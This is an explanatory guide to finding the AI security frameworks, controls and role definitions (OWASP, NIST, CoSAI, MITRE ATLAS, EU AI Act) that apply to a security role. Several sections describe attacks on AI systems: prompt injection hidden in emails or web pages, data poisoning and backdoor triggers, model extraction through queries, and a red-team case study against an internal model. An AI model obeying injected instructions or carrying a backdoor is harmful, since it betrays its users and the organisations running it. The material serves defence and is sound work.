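# How to find the AI security frameworks and controls that apply to a security role

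## What AI security frameworks are and why the right one depends on the role

An AI security framework is a published structure for organising the work of protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems against attack. Some frameworks catalogue the methods of attackers, some list protective measures, and some lay out how an organisation should run its security work from year to year. Government agencies, standards bodies, industry coalitions, volunteer communities and software companies all publish them. The supply is large: the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, a table released in September 2026, links 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its guidance on web security.)

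Hardly anyone needs all 25 frameworks. A defender, meaning someone who protects the AI systems that an organisation runs or uses, has to recognise an attack and limit the damage. A model developer, an organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model, must also guard the training data and the finished model. Regulators and auditors need proof that others have met their obligations. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), offers defenders a way to work out which frameworks apply to their role. CoSAI sees putting the frameworks into practice as the most pressing difficulty now.

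### Frameworks, standards, controls, laws and certifications

The smallest unit in most of these documents is the control, a specific measure that reduces a risk. Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition of OWASP's main AI list, recommends several for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. They include giving agents tools that can only read data and requiring a person's approval for anything hard to reverse, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*. Both count as controls because one person can put them in place and another can check that they are there.

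A framework organizes controls, attacks or goals so that people can find the ones they need. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024. It groups the desired results of security work under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Following a framework is usually voluntary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) state that *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks on AI, creates no legal requirement.

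A standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has agreed through a formal procedure, often worded so that an outsider can check whether an organisation meets it. In an overview of the field, the software company Red Hat describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. However, any group can call its document a standard. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had been given an "Agent Control Standard". OWASP is an open community, so a reader who needs a formal standard, for example for a contract, should check who issued a document rather than rely on its title.

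Whether a law applies to someone often depends on their role. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Fines run up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. Constantin points out that the Act governs products and does not cover how a customer deploys an agent. An agent's maker may therefore have to report a flaw within a day even though the Act doesn't require its customer to report it.

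Certification is an outside assessor's statement that an organisation meets a given standard or set of criteria. The CSAI Foundation (2026), an initiative of the industry body Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), offers a certification called STAR for AI. Certificates help regulators and customers who cannot inspect everything themselves, but they prove less than they seem to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the case of SolarWinds, an American software company. Attackers compromised its build pipeline, the systems that turn source code into a finished product. Throughout the compromise, the company held attestations under ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used information security schemes. The case shows that an organisation with a certified management system can still suffer a serious break-in, though a single case cannot show how much certification lowers risk on average.

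### Six questions that the documents answer

Sorting the documents by publisher is not much help, since NIST and OWASP each publish several kinds. It is more useful to sort them by the question that each one mainly answers:

- How do attackers behave? ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques of attacks on AI systems.
- Which weaknesses are common? OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots.
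- Which controls should an organisation apply? The AI Controls Matrix, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is a catalogue of controls for AI systems.
- How should an organisation manage the work? NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides it into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.
- Who is accountable? The paper for defenders from CoSAI sets out the duties of five groups inside an organisation, from its leaders to the testers who stage attacks on its systems.
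- What does the law require? The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on organisations that supply or use AI systems in the European Union.

Some documents fit more than one category. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, for example, is a free 384-page guide that covers threats, controls, testing and privacy. Still, a document's usefulness to a reader depends largely on the main question it was written to answer, and someone who chooses the wrong one may find nothing they can use.

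Suppose an insurer has trained a model that prices policies, and lets brokers query it online. An auditor asks what stops a competitor from copying the model by sending it thousands of queries. The insurer's security team hands over a printout of ATLAS with the relevant technique highlighted. The printout shows that the team knows about the attack, but not whether anyone has capped the number of queries per broker, who set the cap, or whether it has ever stopped anything. The team needs an entry from a catalogue of controls (a limit on queries), the configuration that enforces the limit, and a log of the requests it has refused. Even a catalogue that listed a countermeasure for every attack would not answer the auditor, because it would not show that the insurer had adopted any of them.

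According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS prescribes neither controls nor governance practices, so organisations have to combine it with other frameworks. CoSAI found that it also lacks defensive playbooks, and according to *STRIDE-AI* (2026) it has no workflow for assessing a system. Cisco and the STRIDE-AI researchers were each introducing their own framework, which gave them a reason to emphasise the gaps in others. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so its lack of an audit procedure matters only if someone tries to use it for auditing. Conversely, an analyst who must decide whether a burst of odd queries is an attack will find little help in ISO/IEC 42001 and much more in ATLAS.

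### The attacks behind the vocabulary

Four attacks come up throughout this literature.

Prompt injection is input that makes an LLM behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. An attacker can type it into a chat or hide it in a web page or email that the model will read later. Vassilev and colleagues classify the second method separately, as indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's text in the same stream and cannot reliably tell which it should follow. For example, an assistant that can read and send mail might forward the user's invoices because of an instruction buried in an incoming message.

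Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of the OWASP list. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP concedes that it would fall outside the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to test, because an attack that everyone blocks leaves much the same record as one that nobody attempts.

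In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. CoSAI notes that the damage may not show until months later. In a variant called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. When a company buys a finished model, any poisoning of the original training data happened before the purchase, so the company can do little except question the supplier and test the model.

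In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries, recording the answers and training a second model to imitate them. The attacker doesn't break in, and each request can look like normal use, so the usual controls are request quotas and monitoring for unusual patterns of use.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who obtains the file containing them can run the model without its owner. Unlike copying a model through queries, stealing its weights requires access to the machines that store them, for instance through a stolen password or a bribed employee. The defences are conventional computer security measures, such as strict access rules and encryption. OWASP therefore lists copying through queries under attacks by input, and a direct leak of the running model under conventional threats. The two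 threats also affect different organisations, since a firm that only rents access to a model over the internet stores no weights that could be stolen.

Sources use different names for these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "model extraction" for what Red Hat's overview calls "model theft", the AI Exchange calls "model exfiltration" and Infosecurity Magazine's account of the OWASP list calls "model cloning". Someone who takes Red Hat's term to mean stolen weights could encrypt the model file but leave the query interface unprotected.

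### Fragmentation and the founding of MOSAIC

Confusion of this kind was one reason why several of the main publishers met in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 April 2026. The OWASP AI Exchange convened the meeting, with the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, as co-host. The participants agreed to coordinate their work under the name MOSAIC, for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination. CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists eight charter members:

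- Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML)
- Center for Internet Security (CIS)
- Cloud Security Alliance
- CoSAI
- NIST
- OWASP AI Exchange
- OWASP GenAI Security Project
- SANS Institute

The standards organisations that gathered under MOSAIC were complaining about their own guidance. In the SANS Institute's announcement, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), research chief Rob T. Lee says that students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. SANS also maintains that this has consequences in real incidents, but it names no incident that conflicting guidance caused. There is better evidence of wasted effort. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) cites analyses of organisations where the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, the risk and engineering teams adopt NIST's AI Risk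 Management Framework, and the lawyers read the EU AI Act on their own. Each group treats its work as a separate project, with its own inventory of AI systems and its own risk register.

The agreement was modest. Participants keep their full independence, share information through GitHub, and intend to agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk". Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange and led the meeting, told OWASP's board in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026) that MOSAIC would at worst amount to a map of initiatives in a standard format plus a few issues to align on, and that at best the field would speak with "one voice". He also asked the board to hurry, in case another participant set up a rival repository first.

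MOSAIC has delivered little since then. At the founding, the AI Exchange presented a shared taxonomy, still in beta, that links terms and controls across the participants' documents through the open-source platform OpenCRE. A website and a public repository followed. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* listed the common definitions, a standard template for describing each initiative, and a first joint topic as work in progress. That topic is the identity of AI agents, with NIST as convenor. The *Roadmap* also set a target date of 1 August 2026 for a charter that the member institutions would formally accept. As of early December 2026, there is no known public announcement of a finished charter or agreed definitions.

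New documents kept coming in the meantime. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a member of MOSAIC, published a new Top 10, the Agent Control Standard and the crosswalk over the summer. Outside MOSAIC, the Open Secure AI Alliance formed in late July and a week later proposed its own guidelines for reporting incidents involving AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

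Some of this variety is harmless. An attack catalogue and a management standard differ because their readers need different things, and merging them would help neither group. The waste is in documents that answer the same question in incompatible terms. MOSAIC could fix that, but even if it fully succeeded, an analyst and an auditor would still need different documents.

### From a role to a set of controls

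For now the sorting falls to the person who has to act, and it runs in this order:

1. Name the role: what the organisation does in making or using the AI system, and what the person does inside the organisation.
2. Choose the documents that answer that role's questions, which differ for defenders, model developers and regulators.
3. Turn those documents into a list of specific controls, with evidence for each.
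4. Link the frameworks that overlap, so that one control and one record can serve several of them.
5. Divide the controls with suppliers and customers, so that each has an owner.

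## Establishing which roles an organisation and a person hold

Everyone who needs AI security guidance has two roles. One is their organisation's role in the supply chain, such as training the model or building an application on it. The other is their job function, such as monitoring for attacks or auditing. For example, an analyst at a company that trains models and an analyst at a hospital that rents a chatbot may both look for attacks, but only the first has training data and weights to protect.

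Publishers usually organise their guidance by only one of these roles. The AI Controls Matrix and the Risk Map, CoSAI's catalogue of AI risks and controls, use supply-chain roles. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mostly uses tasks. Its *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* covers work such as design, deployment, testing and governance, and lists senior leadership and the board among those responsible for governance. Someone who consults only the AI Controls Matrix learns what the company must do, but not which part of it is their own job. With only NIST's descriptions, they can identify the task, but it may belong to a supplier. NIST also warns that a supplier's tolerance for risk may differ from that of the organisation using its technology, so the reader cannot safely rely on the supplier's view of who does what.

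The word "persona" can mislead because CoSAI uses it for a standard supply-chain role, while Microsoft uses it for the people and processes that create and run a piece of software. In Microsoft's sense, one employee can have several personas, and an unattended AI agent can have one too.

### The main role vocabularies

The oldest of the four vocabularies comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually known by its number, 22989. Pivot Point Security (2025), a consultancy, lists its six main roles and their sub-roles. In plain terms they are:

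- AI producer: designs, develops and tests AI systems or models. Another name for it is AI developer.
- AI provider: offers a platform, product or service that uses AI.
- AI customer: uses an AI product or service, or passes it on to its own users.
- AI partner: supplies a service to someone else's AI work. Data providers, system integrators, evaluators and auditors belong here.
- AI subject: a person or organisation that the system affects, such as someone whose data it processes.
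- Relevant authority: a policy maker or regulator.

A company that trains a model and sells access to it is both producer and provider. The standard allows one entity to hold several of the roles, as Holistic AI, a software vendor, points out.

CoSAI divides the supply chain more finely. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) defines eight personas:

- Model Provider: develops, trains or tunes models.
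- Data Provider: supplies data for training, evaluation or use.
- AI Platform Provider: supplies computing power and platform services. A company's own infrastructure team counts.
- AI Model Serving: runs the software that receives queries and returns the model's answers.
- Agentic Platform and Framework Providers: supply the tools with which others build and run AI agents.
- Application Developer: builds models into applications, products or services.
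- AI System Users: use the finished application without developing or deploying any of it.
- AI System Governance: sets the security rules for AI systems and checks that others follow them. Risk officers, compliance teams and governance boards belong here.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has five roles, and the Alliance publishes separate guidance for them. A model provider's audit policies should focus on the development of the model, according to *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. An application provider's policies should cover AI features, user interactions and the protection of end users, according to *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*. An orchestrated service provider sits between the two and makes models available for others to build on. Its audit policies should cover deployment infrastructure, scaling and connections to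 other software, according to *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*. The cloud service provider supplies the underlying computing, and the AI customer uses the result.

The EU's AI Act uses fewer roles and attaches legal duties to them. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into many different systems. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. When employees use a system at work, the deployer is normally their employer. The Act also has roles for importers, distributors and the authorised representatives of providers outside the EU.

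The table arranges the four vocabularies by activity to help readers find the right entry in each document. Terms that match may still carry different duties.

| What the organisation does | ISO/IEC 22989 | Risk Map persona | AI Controls Matrix | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains or substantially modifies a model | Producer | Model Provider | Model provider | Provider, if it places a general-purpose model on the market |
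| Supplies data | Partner | Data Provider | No match | No match |
| Runs a model so that others can query it | Disputed: partner or provider | AI Model Serving | Orchestrated service provider | No separate role |
| Supplies computing power or a platform | Disputed: partner or provider | AI Platform Provider | Cloud service provider; in part orchestrated service provider | No separate role |
| Supplies tools for building agents | Nearest: partner | Agentic Platform and Framework Providers | Nearest: orchestrated service provider | No separate role |
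| Builds an application and releases it | Provider; also customer of its own suppliers | Application Developer | Application provider | Provider of an AI system |
| Uses a finished system at work | Customer | AI System Users, plus AI System Governance | AI customer | Deployer |
| Sets and checks internal rules | Disputed: customer, authority or no match | AI System Governance | No separate role | No separate role |
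| Is affected by a system | Subject | No match | No match | Affected person, who has rights but no provider or deployer duties |
| Makes or enforces the law | Relevant authority | No clear match | No match | Public authority |

### Where the terms do not match

"Provider" is the most confusing role name because its definition varies between sources. A company that trains and releases a model is a producer in the ISO standard, a Model Provider under CoSAI and a provider under the AI Act. A company that builds a travel assistant on that model is a provider under both the ISO standard and the AI Act, but an Application Developer under CoSAI. If a contract requires "the provider" to test for prompt injection without defining the term, either company could plausibly claim that the other is responsible. Anyone who uses the term should state which definition they are using and what the company provides.

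An organisation's ISO role also depends on which party it is dealing with. The maker of the travel assistant is a provider to the travellers and a customer of the company that trained the model. The AI Act calls the maker a "downstream provider", meaning a provider that integrates an AI model into its own system. Buying access to the model does not by itself make the maker a deployer under the Act.

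A deployer can also miss duties by choosing only the persona that sounds closest. A hospital that buys a finished triage tool will probably look under AI System Users, where CoSAI lists only three duties: follow the policies on appropriate use, report problems, and limit the data entered. Those duties suit a nurse, but the hospital must also decide which risks it accepts, keep a register of them and prepare for incidents. CoSAI assigns this work to AI System Governance, so a deployer needs both personas.

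Two CoSAI documents conflict on whether the governance persona has an equivalent role in the ISO standard. CoSAI's responsibility framework maps the persona to the AI customer, and also to the relevant authority where governance includes enforcing regulatory obligations. But CoSAI's *Framework Mappings Style Guide*, the manual for people who maintain the Risk Map, says the persona has no direct ISO equivalent and should not be mapped. The style guide's position is stronger, because Pivot Point Security lists policy makers and regulators as the relevant authorities, and a bank's compliance department is neither. Governance is a job function rather than a supply-chain role, since every organisation in the chain needs someone to do it, including those that train models.

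Pivot Point Security places platform providers under the ISO role of provider, while CoSAI classes its AI Platform Provider primarily as a partner and adds "provider" when the platform serves application developers. CoSAI also classes makers of agent tools as ISO partners, although Pivot Point Security's list has no such sub-role. The ISO standard dates from July 2022, before most of today's agent tools existed, so CoSAI had to stretch the standard's roles to fit them. CoSAI says that no framework's maintainers have reviewed or approved the Risk Map's mappings. The mappings are useful for orientation, but a contract or an audit should cite the standard itself.

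### How the Risk Map went from two personas to eight

The Risk Map began with two personas, both also used in Google's Secure AI Framework. A model creator trains or develops models, and a model consumer uses them to build products. This pair is easy to remember and works for a software company that rents a model from a laboratory, but it has no obvious place for a data broker, a company that hosts other people's models, or an office that only uses a finished assistant. An ordinary user who chose "model consumer" because of its name would have received controls meant for developers.

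CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* gives a reason to divide roles more finely than the cloud industry's split between provider and customer. AI systems combine models trained on third-party data, platforms that join several vendors' products, and agents that act on a user's behalf, so a two-party split doesn't identify which of several suppliers should fix a fault. The paper doesn't discuss the two personas, but the same objection applies to a map that uses only them.

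CoSAI currently has eight personas, but other figures are easy to find in its material. In April 2026 the front page of the CoSAI repository that holds the Risk Map still named only the model creator and the model consumer. In June the Risk Map's introduction mentioned seven personas without listing them, and a later passage still described controls as belonging to a "Model Creator or Model Consumer". The responsibility framework, which CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May 2026, names and defines all eight, although its appendix divides responsibilities among only five parties, with no column for data providers, model serving or governance. The eight are the ones to use because no other figure comes with a full and current set of definitions.

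These leftovers matter to anyone who works from a saved copy. A spreadsheet that tags a control "Model Consumer" predates the change, and its owner should look the control up again rather than swap in "AI System Users". CoSAI has also archived the short questionnaire that sorted people into the two old personas. Its replacement, the Risk Map Explorer, shows the risks and controls linked to the personas a user selects, without a score or maturity grade. The tool can't check whether those personas are the right ones, so the user has to work out which apply before using it.

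### When a change to the system changes the role

Under the AI Act, a company can become a provider without building anything. For high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, Article 25 gives three ways in which a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the obligations differently.
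- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system's conformity with the Act, and if it affects that conformity or changes the system's intended purpose.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

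A change of purpose is the easiest of these to overlook because the software can stay the same, so an engineer checking for code changes would miss it. For example, a bank might buy a general-purpose chatbot to summarise documents, which is not a high-risk use. If a manager later has it assess the creditworthiness of loan applicants, the bank has changed the chatbot's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system.

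General-purpose models have a separate test, set out in guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider of it. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on duties only for its modification.

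Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, comes nowhere near these limits. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (another name for a weight) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would have needed:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

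Under the guidelines, the limit is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If a bank fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, it uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the limit. If the bank could not establish the original figure, the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10²² operations, and the bank would still use only about one seven-thousandth of it.

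Suppose the same bank puts its own name on the fine-tuned model, builds an assistant around it and gives the assistant to its staff. In ISO terms, the bank is a producer because it trained the model further, a provider because it offers the assistant as a service to its departments, and a customer because those departments use it. Under the AI Act, it is both provider and deployer of the assistant, since putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. On these figures, it is not a provider of the general-purpose model.

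Under CoSAI's personas, the bank is an Application Developer, its staff are AI System Users and its risk officers belong to AI System Governance. The bank also appears to be a Model Provider, though the wording leaves some doubt. That persona includes organisations that tune models, but its definition also refers to significant changes made "for distribution", and the bank distributes nothing externally. Treating the fine-tuning as part of building an application fits worse, because CoSAI's Application Developer does only light customisation, such as writing instructions for the model or having it consult retrieved documents. If the bank runs everything on its own servers, it also takes on the AI Model Serving and AI Platform Provider personas, for a total of six out of eight.

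So the bank can be a model developer for security purposes but not under EU law on general-purpose models. The compute test measures how much computing a modification took, which is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Fine-tuning on a few examples can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and a poisoned file can do damage in a small training run as well as in a large one. Even a correct legal finding that the bank is "not a provider" therefore doesn't justify dropping the controls on training data.

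### Questions that settle the role

An organisation should answer these questions separately for each AI system, because a company can train one model, rent another and buy payroll software that contains a third. CoSAI's implementation plan therefore begins with an inventory of every current and planned AI system, and a list of vendors sorted by role.

1. Has the organisation trained the model or changed its weights? If so, it is a model developer for security purposes, even if the change was small.
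2. Has it built the application, for example by writing the model's standing instructions, connecting a database or giving the model tools? If so, it is an application developer.
3. Who administers the software and machines that run the model? If the organisation does, it also has the role of a platform or serving provider.
4. Whose name does the system carry, and who may use it? The answers show whether the organisation might be a provider under the AI Act.
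5. What do people use the system for, and did the supplier intend that use? An organisation that uses a system at work is a deployer, and a new high-risk use can make it a provider.
6. What can the reader personally change, and what must they produce? An analyst might adjust detection rules and write incident reports, while an auditor changes nothing and delivers findings. This gives the job function.

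For the bank's assistant, a security analyst could record the result in two lines: "Supply-chain roles: model developer, application developer, deployer; provider of the system under the AI Act. Job function: monitoring." The record should also include a date and the name of the person who can confirm the answers. For the first question, that person is usually an engineer rather than a lawyer.

A list of controls that nobody in the organisation could carry out suggests that someone has set the role wrongly. For example, a company that rents access to a model over the internet but is made responsible for encrypting the weights has probably classed itself as a model developer by mistake. The opposite error is to assign nearly every control to the supplier when the company's own engineers wrote the instructions and connected the customer database. This error is harder to notice because it leaves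 the company with less work. The engineers' work makes the company an application developer, regardless of how the purchasing department described the deal.

Disagreement between departments is another sign, though not proof. If the lawyers call the organisation a deployer and the engineers call it a developer, both may be right, as they could be at the bank. But if nobody can explain the difference by pointing to the definitions, one department may be working from an out-of-date description of the system. Roles can also change, so the organisation should go through the questions again whenever it fine-tunes the system, gives it a new brand name, moves it to its own servers, releases it to outside customers or puts it to a new use. A bank that recorded itself as a deployer when it bought its chatbot in January can't rely on that entry in June, when the chatbot is assessing loan applicants.

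## Choosing frameworks for defenders by job function

Defenders can rarely change the model itself. If a company's rented chatbot starts revealing customers' details, no one at the company can retrain it. They can change only who may query the model, which tools it may call, and what text goes in and comes out.

The usual first responses to an intruder also help less when the target is an AI model. CoSAI points out in its paper for defenders that a team can't isolate an infected machine or block a malicious address when the attack arrives in ordinary language. It recommends immediately limiting access to the affected model, filtering the model's output for sensitive data, and keeping the prompts and responses for investigators. Recovery is harder too. A team that removes malicious software can check that the machine is clean, but after an attack on a model, it has to work out which decisions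 the model influenced and then watch the model's behaviour for some time.

To prepare for this, the team needs logs of prompts, response times and usage from before the incident, and a contact at the supplier who understands that odd answers can be a security matter. Defenders therefore need procedures more than principles. The analyst can't tell from the principle that AI systems should be resilient whether to switch the chatbot off, or whether they have the authority to do so. But the architect who chose the chatbot's tools and the executive who pays for the night shift are defenders too, and they need different documents from the analyst's.

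### CoSAI's eleven job functions

In a working draft of February 2025, CoSAI sorted the people involved into eleven job functions: executives, chief information security officers (CISOs), service architects, IT architects, security architects, IT operations, security operations, service operations, auditors and policy makers, researchers and data scientists, and ordinary users. It then gave each function a list of frameworks. Four of the lists show how much they differ:

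| Job function | Frameworks in the draft |
|---|---|
| Executive | NIST AI Risk Management Framework; NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0; Zero Trust Maturity Model |
| Security architect | ATT&CK; ATLAS; D3FEND; NIST's classification of attacks on AI; CAPEC; OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications; Zero Trust Maturity Model |
| Security operations | ATT&CK; ATLAS; NIST's classification of attacks on AI; STIX; OCSF; OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications |
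| Auditor or policy maker | NIST AI Risk Management Framework; NIST Risk Management Framework; OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications; NIST's classification of attacks on AI |

ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, D3FEND is its catalogue of countermeasures, and CAPEC is an older MITRE list of attack patterns. The Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps organisations check every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside their network. STIX is a format for exchanging information about threats, and OCSF is a common format for security logs. NIST's Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the AI Risk Management Framework, is a seven-step procedure for choosing and checking controls on any information system.

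The other half of the method is a RACI matrix of twelve activities, from governance to user training. Each function gets one letter per activity. R (responsible) means the function does the work, A (accountable) means it has the final say, C (consulted) means it gives advice, and I (informed) means it hears about the result. The security operations analyst's column has an R only for threat modelling and for incident response with monitoring. The analyst can therefore read the six documents from the first table for material on those two tasks.

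These tables have no official standing. They remain in a copy of the draft on a mirror site, but CoSAI left them out of the paper that its governing board approved on 14 July 2025. CoSAI directs readers to the approved paper in its defender workstream's GitHub repository. The draft is still useful as a worksheet if the reader checks its entries.

### How well the assignments separate the functions

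A list of frameworks for a role is useful only if other roles get different lists. CoSAI's table assigns the OWASP list to ten of the eleven job functions, all except executives, so most readers learn nothing about their own job from seeing it there. The ATLAS assignments are more informative because they cover only four functions: CISOs, security architects, security operations, and researchers and data scientists. But the table assigns ATT&CK to the same four, so readers can't use it to choose between ATLAS and ATT&CK.

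The Zero Trust Maturity Model comes second, with seven job functions, but CoSAI's approved paper criticises it for explicitly leaving out recommendations on integrating AI. The draft also advises organisations to begin with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and a scoping matrix from Amazon Web Services (AWS), but its table doesn't assign the AWS matrix to any job function.

The draft is inconsistent about who should use the Cybersecurity Framework. The summary table assigns it to executives, IT operations, service operations and users. In the chapter on the framework, CoSAI lists a different audience, which includes CISOs, two kinds of architect and auditors but not users. A CISO who reads only the table would miss a framework that the draft recommends to CISOs 'for enterprise-wide governance'.

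Comparing the lists for similar roles is more helpful than reading each list alone. The lists for security architects and security operations share four documents. The architects' list adds D3FEND, CAPEC and the Zero Trust model, which help with designing a system, while the operations list adds STIX and OCSF, which help with collecting and exchanging data about attacks. The draft's table doesn't show which parts of the four shared documents each role should use, so readers still have to decide that themselves.

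### Repairing the responsibility matrix

The RACI matrix should be corrected before anyone copies it into a company's procedures. Five of the rows that need correcting are below. The one on training data comes from a second, more detailed matrix that CoSAI built around the Cybersecurity Framework.

| Activity | Problem in the draft | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance auditing | Auditors are accountable, but nobody is responsible | Head of audit accountable; auditors responsible |
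| AI ethics and fairness | Executives and the CISO are both accountable | Take the row out, or name one accountable executive |
| Securing training data and models | Executives are responsible; data scientists are accountable | Head of the AI team accountable; data scientists and IT operations responsible |
| User training | Users are accountable for their own training | CISO accountable; training staff responsible |
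| Incident response and monitoring | Data scientists are only informed | Data scientists consulted |

The auditing row probably has a gap because each cell in the draft has room for only one letter, and auditors both carry out audits and answer for them. The ethics row has a more serious problem, because CoSAI declares ethics outside the draft's scope but assigns duties for it anyway. The row also lists two accountable parties, which leaves nobody to settle a disagreement between them.

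Checking that each row has exactly one A and at least one R would catch both errors. The row on training data passes that check, even though it assigns the technical work to executives and the final say to data scientists. To catch this kind of error, someone has to ask whether each person can do what their letter requires. The responsible person needs access to the system, and the accountable person needs the authority to direct the work and pay for it.

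The incident row seems incomplete for incidents involving a poisoned model. Security operations can cut off access, but will probably need a data scientist to judge whether the model's behaviour has changed. CoSAI's more detailed matrix does list data scientists as consulted on poisoning. However, it makes IT operations accountable for watching for hostile inputs, while the general matrix makes the CISO accountable for incident response and monitoring. A company has to choose between the two before an incident occurs.

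The general matrix lists auditors as partly responsible for writing security policy, and the detailed one lists them as accountable for risk assessments and for reporting incidents to regulators. An auditor who does this work will later have to judge it, so it is safer to change those letters to C (consulted).

### What the approved paper kept

The approved paper replaces the draft's eleven functions with five groups: strategic leadership, implementers and engineers, operations and monitoring, compliance and governance, and security validation with red teams. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The draft recommended red-team exercises but had no function for red teams. CoSAI has these teams test AI systems by running prompt injection campaigns, trying to copy models through queries, and probing for data leaks.

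The five groups no longer include ordinary users. That is a loss, since one of the paper's own examples is a leak caused by users of a finished product, the Samsung engineers who pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to debug it. An organisation that adopts the five groups should add users back, at least for training and for reporting problems.

Despite CoSAI's promise to help defenders find the frameworks for their role, the approved paper assigns none to any of the five groups. It describes each group's work and reviews the frameworks separately:

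| Framework | What CoSAI valued | What CoSAI found missing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's frameworks | The strongest base for systematic risk management | Practical ways to reduce the risks |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model | Help in securing access to AI systems | Recommendations on integrating AI |
| ATT&CK | Coverage of attacks on conventional infrastructure | Attacks specific to AI |
| ATLAS | Descriptions of attacks on AI | Countermeasures like those in D3FEND |
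| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Advice that teams can act on at once | Other kinds of AI, and links to company-wide risk management |
| AWS Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix | Help in deciding who is responsible for what | Detail on implementation |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A catalogue of more than 1,000 risks | Advice for defenders on reducing them |

Some of these criticisms are now out of date. For instance, NIST has since begun a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The documents that defenders use most directly have changed more.

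### ATLAS for attacks on the model

ATLAS is a grid. Each column is a tactic, something the attacker wants to achieve, and the entries under it are techniques for achieving it. MITRE built it in the same form as ATT&CK. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, 14 of the 16 tactics in the May 2026 release come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker reaches the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it.

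One of its case studies shows how a defender can use the grid. In 2020 Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud resources. The attack had three steps:

1. The team sent the model enough queries to learn how it behaved. This is AI Model Access, and a defender could have spotted it in a log of queries per account.
2. The team trained a copy and searched for inputs that the copy mishandled. This is AI Attack Staging. When an attacker does it on their own machines, the defender has nothing to observe.
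3. The team sent those inputs to the real model, which approved resources it should have refused. A defender could have found this by comparing approvals with the company's rules.

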